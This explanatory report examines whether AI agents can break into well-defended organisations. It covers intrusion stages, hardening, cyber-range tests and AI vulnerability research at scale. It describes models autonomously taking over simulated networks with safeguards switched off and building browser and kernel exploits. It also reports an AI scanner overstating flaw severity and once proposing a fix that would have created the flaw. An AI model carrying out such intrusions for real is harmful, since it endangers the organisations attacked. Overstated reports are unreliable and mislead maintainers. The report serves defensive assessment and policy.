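# Can AI break into well-defended organisations? Automated hacking, vulnerability research at scale, and what tests can show

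## How an intrusion works and what makes a target well defended

A computer intrusion is an attacker's unauthorised entry into an organisation's machines, usually to steal data, spy or extort money. Until recently, skilled people did nearly all of this work. AI systems built on large language models can now find flaws in software, write code to exploit them, and carry an attack through a simulated company network without human help. Researchers and security officials disagree about whether such systems can reliably do the same to organisations that patch their software, restrict access and watch their networks, and about whether attackers, as well as AI laboratories, can automate the search for new flaws. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI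 models had taken over a simulated network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's adviser on digital defence, responded the same day in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), writing that progress in these models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

### The stages of an intrusion

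A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. A flaw that the software's maker does not know about is called a zero-day, and no fix for it exists. Once someone publishes the flaw, usually with a fix (a patch), it becomes a known vulnerability, but attackers can still use it on any machine that has not been patched. A misconfiguration is a mistake in how someone set up the software, such as leaving a payroll folder open to every employee. An attacker with a stolen password may not need a flaw in the software.

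Attackers can exploit the same flaw first as a zero-day and then as a known vulnerability. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, reports in *M-Trends 2026* (2026) that at least four groups probably exploited a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business software, before SAP issued a patch in April 2025. Six more groups exploited it after the patch.

Harrow Pumps is an invented company with 400 staff. It has a gateway through which people log in from home, a few dozen Windows servers, a help desk, and a research department whose designs a competitor would pay for. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a test of 18 AI models by an American government contractor, divides an attack on this sort of network into seven stages. ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that MITRE (2026) says is based on real-world observations, is much more detailed. It lists 15 tactics and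 227 techniques for company networks, according to the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Real attackers also skip stages and return to earlier ones, but seven stages are enough to follow an attack on Harrow.

In *reconnaissance*, the attacker finds out what outsiders can see of Harrow without exploiting any flaw: the make of the gateway, the names of the IT staff and the pattern of the email addresses.

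*First access* is the stage where new flaws matter most, though there are many other ways in. Harrow has put off updating its gateway, so an attacker can use a known vulnerability. The attacker could also use a leaked password, if the gateway requires nothing else, or call the help desk pretending to be a locked-out engineer. If the gateway were patched and the help desk alert to impersonation, the attacker might have to find or buy a zero-day.

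Three collections of real cases show roughly how often each route works. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (Verizon, 2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Mandiant's figures come from its own investigations in 2025. *IR trends Q3 2026* (Johnson, 2026) covers the cases that Cisco's Talos team handled that quarter.

| Way in | Verizon | Mandiant | Johnson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaw | 31% | 32% | one third |
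| Deception | 16% phishing, 6% pretexting (an invented story, often by phone) | 11% voice phishing, 6% email phishing | slightly over one third |
| Stolen or abused credentials | 13% | 9% | among the commonest, no share given |

The firms classify their cases differently, and Security Point Break (2026) notes that some of the fall in Verizon's figure for credentials comes from a change in method. Even so, in both annual collections, about two thirds of intrusions began with something other than an exploited flaw.

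Attackers exploited both new and old flaws. The three that Mandiant met most often in 2025 were zero-days in internet-facing business servers. *M-Trends 2026*, Google's summary of the same investigations (Kutscher, 2026), estimates that exploitation began, on average, seven days before a patch was released. Johnson describes state-backed Chinese spies who routinely enter telecoms companies with valid logins and a vulnerability catalogued in 2023. Slow repair helps such attackers. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median full repair took 43 days.

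Harrow's intruder now has a *foothold*, a first point of access inside the network, and wants to keep it after a restart or a password change. An extra account or an ordinary remote-support program can be enough, and neither requires a new flaw. In 10% of Mandiant's cases, the intruder used a foothold that another group had established. Kutscher reports that the median time from first entry to hand-off to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

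An intruder can next use *stolen credentials*. Employees leave passwords in scripts and shared folders, and programs store login tokens on disk. At Harrow, the intruder finds a script containing the password for the nightly backup account. Patching would not have fixed this, because the problem was careless password storage.

The intruder then needs *higher privileges*, meaning an administrator's rights instead of an ordinary user's. An unpatched flaw in the operating system or a misconfiguration can provide them. At Harrow, for example, somebody once gave the backup account administrator rights on every server to solve a problem and never removed them.

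*Lateral movement* means moving from one compromised machine to others in the same network. The intruder uses the backup account to log in to one machine after another until they reach the research department's server, and would need another exploit only if something blocked the way. They then complete the *objective* by copying files. In tests, the objective is more often administrator control of the domain, the group of Windows machines that share one directory of accounts, because whoever controls the directory can usually reach everything else.

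The whole attack took one known vulnerability, one poorly protected password and one overly broad permission. Many real intrusions look like this. Kutscher writes that the vast majority of successful ones "still stem from fundamental human and systemic failures", and the head of the NCSC, quoted in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, says far too many significant incidents happen because fundamentals "are not in place". *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, most of them also got in by basic means, including exposed credentials.

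Skill at finding zero-days is therefore only part of what matters. A model could get all the way through Harrow without it. After first access, a model has to work out which of forty servers is worth reaching and which account can log in to it, and it could get stuck there even if it finds new flaws easily.

### Three levels of defence

Five controls would have made Harrow a harder target. Patching would have closed the hole in the gateway. Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a physical key, in addition to a password. Segmentation divides a network into parts and limits the traffic between them, which could have kept the intruder's first machine from reaching the research server. Endpoint detection is software on each computer that records what programs do and blocks or reports suspicious behaviour. A response team reads the alerts and acts on them by disconnecting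 a machine or cancelling an account. Large organisations usually house that team in a security operations centre.

Attackers have ways around each of these defences. Mandiant describes a criminal group whose members rang help desks, posed as employees and asked for changes to the multi-factor settings. Gateways and routers often cannot run endpoint detection, which is one reason spies favour them. The ransomware gangs in Johnson's cases mostly disabled endpoint detection where they found it. Attackers do this often enough that the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) split the "defense evasion" category into hiding from defenders and damaging their tools.

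A network is *weakly defended* if it has unpatched flaws, exposed credentials or loose access rights, and nobody responds to alerts. Harrow and The Last Ones, an earlier AISI test network, are both weakly defended. A network is *hardened* if its owners have patched, configured and segmented it in line with good practice, whether or not anyone monitors it. It is *actively defended* if people or software monitor it and respond during an attack.

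A network can be hardened without being actively defended. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the protections of AISI's Zero Energy network: single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection. The network had no security operations centre, and no human or AI responded to incidents. Endpoint protection makes the distinction slightly less clear because it can stop a program without anyone's help, but that is much less than hunting down the intruder who ran it.

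Buying monitoring tools does not make a network actively defended. In Kutscher's figures, the median intrusion went undetected for 14 days overall and 122 days in espionage cases. Only 52% of victims found the first evidence themselves. The figures cover only organisations that were breached, and they leave out defenders who removed an intruder within minutes and never called Mandiant.

Most real organisations are better defended in some places than in others. A bank with an excellent response team may depend on a supplier whose defences are much like Harrow's. Among the outside suppliers Verizon studied, only 23% had fully fixed missing or weak multi-factor login on their cloud accounts. For weak passwords and wrongly set permissions, it took almost eight months to resolve half of the problems.

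Confusingly, engineers also use "hardened" for a single product, such as a web browser, built so that one flaw gives an attacker very little. OpenAI applies the word to individual systems when it defines its "Critical" level of cyber capability. One test for that level is whether a model can build working zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. Breaking an up-to-date browser takes previously unknown flaws, often several in a chain. A hardened network combines many products, accounts and permissions, and an attacker who finds a password in the wrong place can defeat it even if every product works as designed. Harrow could put the best browser on all its laptops and still be weakly defended. Success against a hardened product is therefore weak evidence of success against a hardened network, and vice versa.

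### Agents and how people test them

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To attack anything, it needs an agent framework (also called a "harness" or "scaffolding"), which is software that lets the model run tools, keep notes and act over many steps. The framework gives the model an objective, and the model replies with a command. The framework runs the command on a real machine and returns the output to the model, which replies with another command, and the cycle repeats, perhaps thousands of times. The model and framework together are called an agent.

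The software framework around a model can matter as much as the model. Booz Allen first tested its 18 models with almost no framework, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 on its index while Claude Mythos scored 80. With an attack framework, Claude Sonnet rivalled Mythos. The framework probably helped by providing notes, memory and feedback, which address weaknesses that the security-testing company Irregular listed in late 2025, when agents were much less capable. In Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the models wrote correct commands but lost track of long plans, forgot what they had learned about the network, and failed to change course at a dead end. A deployed model also has safeguards, which are the training, filters and access rules that make it refuse or limit help with hacking. Testers sometimes switch these off to see what the model can do without them,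 as AISI did with Zero Energy.

Testers use four main kinds of test, and they differ a great deal in how closely they resemble an attack on a company.

Capture-the-flag puzzles are small, self-contained exercises in which the solver must break something to recover a hidden piece of text, the flag. On Cybench, a widely used public set, the best scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. But Irregular warns that public puzzles may have been in models' training data, so it keeps its own puzzles private.

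In a flaw-finding benchmark, a model gets some software and has to find what is wrong with it. Booz Allen used two compiled programs without their source code. One was a small program with a flaw the testers had planted, and the other was a large production library with a real flaw that nobody had seen before.

Cyber ranges are simulated networks on which an agent can safely attempt several or all stages of an intrusion. The builders often include a planted route, a chain of weaknesses added so that the range can be solved. They can also vary the agent's starting access, as Booz Allen did by running each model with and without a stolen employee credential.

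In authorised tests of live networks, an organisation lets testers attack its real systems within agreed limits. Mandiant's attack teams now use AI-driven techniques in these tests. Live networks have real users, years of accumulated clutter and sometimes defenders who do not know that a test is under way. But no two networks are alike, which makes it hard to compare AI models.

Testers' own labels do not always match these categories. Booz Allen calls its network "live" and "defended", but it was a controlled environment, which makes it a cyber range. Booz Allen used the logs and intrusion sensors it describes to verify how far each model had got, which does not amount to active defence.

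## Four views on whether AI can break well-defended organisations

Few people who follow these tests doubt that an AI agent could break into a company as careless as Harrow Pumps. The disagreement is about whether one could break into organisations that patch their software, limit what each account can reach and watch their networks. There are four views on this, and some people hold more than one of them; the NCSC, for example, has published support for three.

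### Hardened targets are now within reach

OpenAI has made the boldest formal claim, that its model GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The level comes from its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, which defines levels of dangerous capability and the protections each one calls for. OpenAI rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, "High" for cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it first reported that a model might be above "High", saying it could not rule out that Astra, which was still in development, had reached "Critical". On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that it had, and two days later released it as GPT-6 Astra.

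The system card, the safety document that OpenAI published for the release, gives two criteria. A model is Critical if it meets either of them:

- It can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", and can do so "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".
- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", and can do so "given only a high level desired goal".

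Because either is enough, a model could earn the rating by breaking browsers, without ever taking over a company's network. Most of the evidence OpenAI describes concerns products. Its experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's kernel (its core), set a goal, and let it run up to 64 subordinate agents. People who use AI for this work normally steer it away from dead ends, but here the experts could only supervise for safety and check the results.

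Astra found several unknown flaws in the browser and, after 29 hours, had a working attack that escaped the sandbox, the sealed compartment in which a browser runs web pages. The experts then realised that their copy lacked some of the protections in the official release. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. It needed less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the operating system.

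For hardened networks, the main evidence is AISI's Zero Energy range, which both Astra models took over in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never did so in AISI's tests. The argument also relies heavily on the pace of progress, since AISI reported the first model to finish The Last Ones, a small network with weak defences, only in April. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC called the December result "a significant step up in cyber capability". *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency wants organisations to reassess their resilience now.

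Hardening a network leaves some ways in, but it makes them so laborious to find that few people have the skill and patience to do so. An AI agent that searches for hours without guidance doesn't need patience or a salary, so there is reason to expect hardening to lose some of its value.

People who hold this view concede that AISI's results do not show what a member of the public could do to a company that watches its network, because AISI ran its tests with safeguards off and nobody responding to the intrusion. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI limits its claim to what Astra can do "with the right tools and access".

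One outside test is harder to reconcile with the rating. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in a widely deployed database and a current mobile phone. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, a term it does not define. Irregular had also turned off the sandbox in its browser challenge, so OpenAI's in-house browser attack goes further than the one Irregular saw, possibly because OpenAI gave the model more time and more helpers. Astra was also hardly better than its predecessor at evasion, with 52% success against 51%, which would matter a great deal on a monitored network.

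### AI multiplies ordinary attacks on neglected weaknesses

A week before the Zero Energy announcement, the NCSC published a post titled "Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster", which Martin (2026) summarises in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC argues that attackers have adopted agent frameworks built for authorised testing, and run them on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. Its staff had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel".

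On this view, AI makes hacking faster. The frameworks work more quickly than people do, search exhaustively, learn from a failure at once and cost little to run against many targets. They can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might have sat unnoticed for years. According to the post, standard good practice would prevent nearly everything its authors have seen.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, had made a broader version of this argument when he launched the agency's annual report on 3 November. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes him predicting more incidents "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now find long-tolerated flaws at scale. Horne blames "tech on the cheap", meaning running systems past the end of their supported life and putting off upgrades to save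 money. State-backed groups benefit too. According to the annual report, they often get in through internet-facing applications that already have a patch available. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly forecasts that hostile actors will probably keep their current goals and pursue them faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale.

The best argument for the view is economic. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, point out that a shortage of skilled people used to limit attacks. An attacker could spend months on one rich target or use a generic tool against thousands of poor ones. AI agents make it affordable to tailor an attack to each of those thousands, and they don't have to be expert hackers for this to be profitable.

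If a successful break-in is worth $10,000 and each attempt takes $5,000 of a specialist's time, the attacker has to succeed half the time to break even. If an agent makes each attempt for $5, one success in 2,000 is enough. At Harrow, the script with the backup password was fairly safe as long as nobody thought a pump maker was worth a week of skilled work. The script was never well protected. Only the cost of that work had kept attackers away from it, and a cheap agent removes that deterrent.

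The NCSC admits that some of the good news may be temporary. Today's frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but future ones might be designed primarily for stealth. The message that "the basics still hold" is also less reassuring to the many organisations that have not done the basics, although, as Horne complains, they have had decades to do so.

The NCSC's November post is compatible with its call, seven days later, for a response to a step change. The post described what attackers were doing with the tools they had, while the December call responded to what two of the strongest models in existence could do with their safeguards off. The advice hardly differs. In December the NCSC told organisations to do the basics faster, by exposing less to the internet and patching within hours.

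The statements could still come into conflict later. Zero Energy's builders had included many of the controls recommended as good practice, and the models got through. If criminals obtained an equally capable model without safeguards, the November advice would remain necessary but might no longer be enough.

### Test scores run ahead of practice

A high score shows what a model can do, but criminals may have no use for those abilities. Adrian Sanabria (2026) argued this in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, published in his security newsletter in September after Booz Allen released its ranking of models. He writes that attackers want easy money and do extra work only when forced to. Flaws that are years old still let them run commands on other people's machines, "keeping attackers well fed". He had seen no increase in the use of zero-days and little sign that attackers were routinely using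 AI to produce them.

Sanabria also objects to what the tests leave out. Booz Allen did not give costs, and he thinks that even a five-figure bill might put attackers off. He found the method unclear on whether the models faced any defenders or security controls, but he assumes they did not. He suggests asking a penetration tester (a person whom companies pay to attack them) how close AI is to doing that job.

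He accepts that attackers already use AI to improve phishing messages, clone websites and carry out parts of an attack. He thinks Booz Allen's test network is fairly similar to those of many real victims, which tend to run Microsoft software on networks with little segmentation. He also notes that GPT-6 Astra got full marks on the network test less than a week after Claude Mythos had been the only model to do so. By his reading of the charts, three more models sometimes finished the test, including GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. He expects criminals to adopt AI quickly if it becomes good enough to carry out a whole attack.

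The argument is strongest for the opportunistic attackers he has in mind. It is weaker for the intruders Mandiant investigates, because the flaws they used most in 2025 were zero-days. It is also less reassuring for a well-defended organisation than for an average one, because an attacker targeting a fully patched company cannot rely on old flaws.

His point about cost is weaker than it was three months ago. Thesis9 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest successful run on Zero Energy used an estimated $50 of computing. A criminal's price would differ, because criminals cannot simply order the model with its safeguards off, but the figure suggests that computing costs alone will not keep attackers away.

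Earlier in the year, sceptics could make the stronger claim that AI was incapable of a whole attack, even in principle. The standard reference was the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries. TechInformed quotes its judgement that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. The report described failures much like those Irregular had listed in late 2025, and noted that nobody had reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish.

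The judgement about long sequences no longer holds. Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests the skills that agents then lacked: planning a long operation, adapting, and recovering when a step fails. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on it, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. That average alone would not count as reliable, but an unbroken run of successes on Zero Energy does, at least for that network. By the summer, several companies' models had also got into real systems during security tests. No criminal had sent them, so these cases show that a model can carry out an autonomous attack outside the laboratory, but not whether attackers have used one to do so.

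The distinction made in February between helping with an attack and carrying one out alone still holds. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, told TechInformed at the time that the absence of fully autonomous attacks "doesn't remove the risk", because attackers were already using AI to find flaws and write exploits. Someone who doubts that AI can carry out attacks alone can fully agree with him.

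### Defenders can gain as much from the same tools

A model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner, who can then fix it. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, bases a national strategy on this. It calls for organisations to search their own systems with the strongest models, fix the flaws they find, and then keep AI-based monitoring in place to catch new attacks at machine speed.

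The defender's main advantage is ownership. In the annual report that Horne launched, the NCSC judged that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who run the environment and can put sensors in it, change it and decide what counts as normal behaviour. Harrow's IT staff could immediately have an agent read every script and shared folder on the network, whereas an intruder has to get in first and then read them without drawing attention.

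Zhuo and colleagues go further and want defenders to build AI attackers of their own. They think existing tools for finding flaws do little to predict how an attack will unfold, whereas an agent that attacks a copy of the system can show which weaknesses an attacker is likely to exploit. They would confine these agents to audited cyber ranges and use the findings to train other agents that can only defend. They argue that safeguards on commercial models cannot replace this work, because an attacker who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

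Some results support the optimists. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, the competing systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had written into the test software and patched 43, TechInformed reports. Britain's Project DROMOS is closer to ordinary conditions. It began as a four-week pilot, grew into a search of live government systems, and found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical. Finding problems is easier than fixing them, though, and Martin doesn't say how many the government has fixed.

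Vetted defenders can also use the best commercial models for security work that the models would refuse to do for other users. In OpenAI's test of writing demonstration exploits, which defenders use to check that a flaw is real, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests under its ordinary safeguards and 92% under the company's access programme for defenders. This advantage lasts only while attackers lack a comparable model without these safeguards.

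CSIS expects a period of "severe vulnerability" before AI defences are in place everywhere, when attackers could move faster than the slow procedures that most organisations still use. It also acknowledges that "the strongest results are still in controlled or pilot settings". The NCSC warns that the structural advantage "is not a given", and Zhuo and colleagues cite recent research predicting that attackers will gain more. A guest commentator for RUSI, a British defence think tank, thinks that if both sides' tools turn out equal, the advantage would move to whatever people can still do better than AI, such as niche technical work or exploiting an insider.

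David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, who co-wrote the November post, thinks attackers gain more from AI than defenders do, at least for now. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal of success because an exploit either works or fails, but defensive work often has no such signal. Defenders' mistakes also affect live systems, where a bad patch can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it, so Martin quotes Chismon as saying that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

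Chismon and CSIS both expect a dangerous period, and neither thinks it must last. They differ more in their practical advice. CSIS wants AI built deeply into defence as soon as possible. Chismon would start by using it for low-risk jobs, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts, and have organisations keep improving their security in the traditional way while researchers work out how to make automated defence safe.

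### The factual questions between them

1. Can AI find and exploit unknown flaws at scale, including in hardened products? OpenAI's rating rests mainly on this.
2. Does success on a weakly defended test network carry over to a hardened one?
3. How much worse do agents perform when people or software respond to them? Noisy agents may not last long on an actively defended network.
4. What happens on live networks, with their real users and accumulated clutter?
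5. Which of these capabilities can attackers obtain, and at what cost? The NCSC's November advice depends on the answer staying roughly as it is.
6. Have real attackers used AI for more than faster exploitation of old weaknesses?
7. Can a well-run organisation repair flaws as quickly as AI finds them? CSIS thinks it could, with enough effort, while Chismon doubts that defenders can yet automate the work safely.
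8. How much can any controlled test reveal about an attack on a real organisation?

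## Can AI find and exploit unknown flaws at scale?

Vulnerability researchers choose a piece of software, search it for new flaws, weed out the false reports and confirm the rest. To show that an attacker could use a flaw, they write an exploit for it, and if the software has several layers of protection, they have to chain that exploit with others. AI agents now do the searching with very little help, and the strongest models can write exploits for well-protected products. People still choose most of the targets and judge which findings matter. That judging is slow, and most of the dispute about AI bug-hunting is about this step.

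### Choosing a target and searching it

In the large programmes, people pick the product and models decide which parts of it to search for flaws. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which introduces a test of attacking skill on real products, describes models trying to take a file from a phone, starting from an app with no special permissions. The models surveyed the parts of the system that might have access to the file, narrowed them to a few, and examined the code of each for a flaw, much as a human researcher would.

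Until recently, a single flaw found by AI was news. Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's bug-hunting team, introduced an agent called Big Sleep in November 2024. In 2025 it found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, that according to Google Cloud only attackers knew about and were about to use. Years of manual inspection had missed it, as had fuzzing, which bombards a program with malformed input until something breaks. Techzine reports that Big Sleep had a hint, because Google's analysts had already seen signs of a coming attack, though they could not find the cause. AI systems found many more flaws in DARPA's contest in August 2025, but the organisers had planted those.

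The counts have since risen quickly. In January 2026 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, announced twelve new flaws. The company AISLE says its AI system found all twelve, and Schneier (2026) quotes its account with approval in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*. Nine days after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that the model had found more than 500 unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries (shared code that anyone can read) "with little to no prompting".

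For ten months, Mandiant has used a chain of AI agents to search source code for flaws. During a live investigation into the theft of a company's code, the agents found more than 100 verified high-severity flaws in that code in two days, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*. The thieves could have run the same search with a comparable tool.

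Google's Chrome team now uses AI to look for unknown flaws continuously. *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a Gemini-based agent that found a flaw more than 13 years old in the browser's code. Chrome versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Google does not credit all of them to its own agents, and outsiders were also sending in many more reports. The team runs its models over the same code repeatedly because one run can miss what another finds. It still uses fuzzing for flaws that arise when distant parts of the code interact.

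The largest programme is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started on 7 April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

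Outsiders cannot check most of this. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may quietly patch flaws they find in their own products, which then never appear in Anthropic's public records. But Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and publishes running totals for those.

### Sorting real flaws from false ones

Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for its open-source work, covering Mythos Preview and other Claude models:

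| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The people who maintain open-source projects, often as volunteers, received 5,087 reports. Anthropic sent 3,225 of these directly, without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

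The outside firms judged 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed to be real, a false-positive rate of about 6%. That is very good, but the rate may be worse among the other 31,590 candidates, because the firms have reviewed only one in six and Anthropic prioritises the findings it thinks are severe. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced, before anyone has sorted them. A finding also counts as real if somebody had already reported it, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because, for example, an attacker could rarely reach the code.

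Mythos Preview has been less accurate about how severe flaws are than about whether they are real. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical.

The harshest public criticism comes from the security company VulnCheck. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, against nearly 38,000 findings, with 15 new fixes since September. VulnCheck takes the ledger's more than 1,600 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic withholds them. The company has also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities to Anthropic. These make up about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers have exploited two of them.

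KIberblick compared the critique with Anthropic's own numbers and concluded that part of it holds and part rests on a misreading. The clearest mistake concerns duplicates, which in the ledger are bugs that Anthropic logged twice, not bugs that someone else also found. The count of fixes is also too low, because the ledger hides most details until a disclosure period ends. Anthropic's overall total is 629 fixes, up from the 421 that VulnCheck itself had noted in September, so there were about 200 new fixes in roughly two months, not 15.

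The low rate of exploitation could mean that the flaws are of little use to attackers, or equally that the programme is working, since private reporting is meant to get flaws fixed before anyone attacks. VulnCheck's claim about the backlog is better supported. Maintainers have fixed only one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and Anthropic says that it and its partners have confirmed many more that they lack the capacity to report.

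Daniel Stenberg, who runs curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, has published unusually detailed verdicts on flaws reported by AI. For a time he was overwhelmed by worthless AI-written reports. By May almost all the reports he received were legitimate, though they came just as fast, according to Anderegg (2026), in *On curl and Mythos*. That month Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, described Mythos's first scan of curl's 178,000 lines of code. After he and his colleagues removed the false positives, one low-severity vulnerability remained. According to Mythos's own report, curl is among the most heavily tested and audited programs of its kind.

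On 5 November an automated Anthropic service called OSS Scanner, which curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about.

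By Stenberg's standard, only 11% of the reports were right. But 41 of the 45 (91%) identified a real problem, which is close to the rate that Anthropic's outside firms found across hundreds of projects. Stenberg and Anthropic can both be right because they are measuring different things. Claude is good at finding faulty code but much too ready to call it a vulnerability. The curl team has also recently tightened its criteria for a vulnerability, which lowers the score.

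Stenberg says the reports are high quality but complains that they are far too long and describe problems no user has ever encountered. Some of the suggested patches were nearly right, but more often a person had to read the whole report and write the fix. He is considering leaving the programme if the findings stay this trivial. Other maintainers have asked Anthropic to report more slowly.

Anthropic accepts that people are now the bottleneck, and has responded partly with money. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* lists $4 million in donations to open-source security groups and a new $35 million fund of credits for using Claude. Another response was OSS Scanner, which skips the outside firms and sends findings to projects that have volunteered. VulnCheck objects that this just moves the checking to the maintainers. That is true, but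 curl's maintainers had agreed to it, and Stenberg expects that somebody else would have sent them the same bugs anyway.

A rich company can automate much more of this work than a volunteer project can. Sorting a Chrome report used to take a person between five minutes and more than half an hour. Google's system now discards spam and duplicates, tries to reproduce each bug, proposes a severity and sends the report to the right team. Other agents write several possible fixes, and a "critic" agent compares them before a developer reviews the result. Google estimates that the automated sorting saves developers hundreds of hours a month. By contrast, a human expert checked each of the early Big Sleep finds published in 2025 before Google reported it, according to Dataconomy's *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection* (2025).

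### From a flaw to a working exploit

Crashing a program shows that it has a flaw, but an attacker usually wants to run commands on the machine. Some earlier tests did not separate the two. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects, and an agent succeeded mainly by reproducing the crash a flaw caused.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far beyond the crash a model gets. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome and Edge, with all of V8's usual protections on. Each flaw has up to 16 steps, grouped in five tiers. A model must first reach the faulty code, then trigger the flaw, gain some control over V8's own memory, break out into the rest of the program's memory, and finally run code of its choice. Software checks each step with random values that change on every run, so a model cannot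 pass by claiming success or by memorising an answer.

In May, the eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested could routinely cause a crash, but only one, GPT-5.5, ran its own code. It did so on one of the 41 flaws, and only when it used OpenAI's own agent software. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) puts that figure at 21 by including runs in which the test software nudged the model to use its time well. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic and ran the Claude models themselves, though the benchmark's makers verified the results.

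For one flaw, the only publicly known exploits worked just some of the time. Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time, which matters to an attacker who may get only one attempt. Lee had discussed the approach it used with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complicated.

Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Because information about the 41 flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI put together a second set of 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public between June and August. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 39.0% on the new set and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%. Sol had scored 78.5% on the original benchmark.

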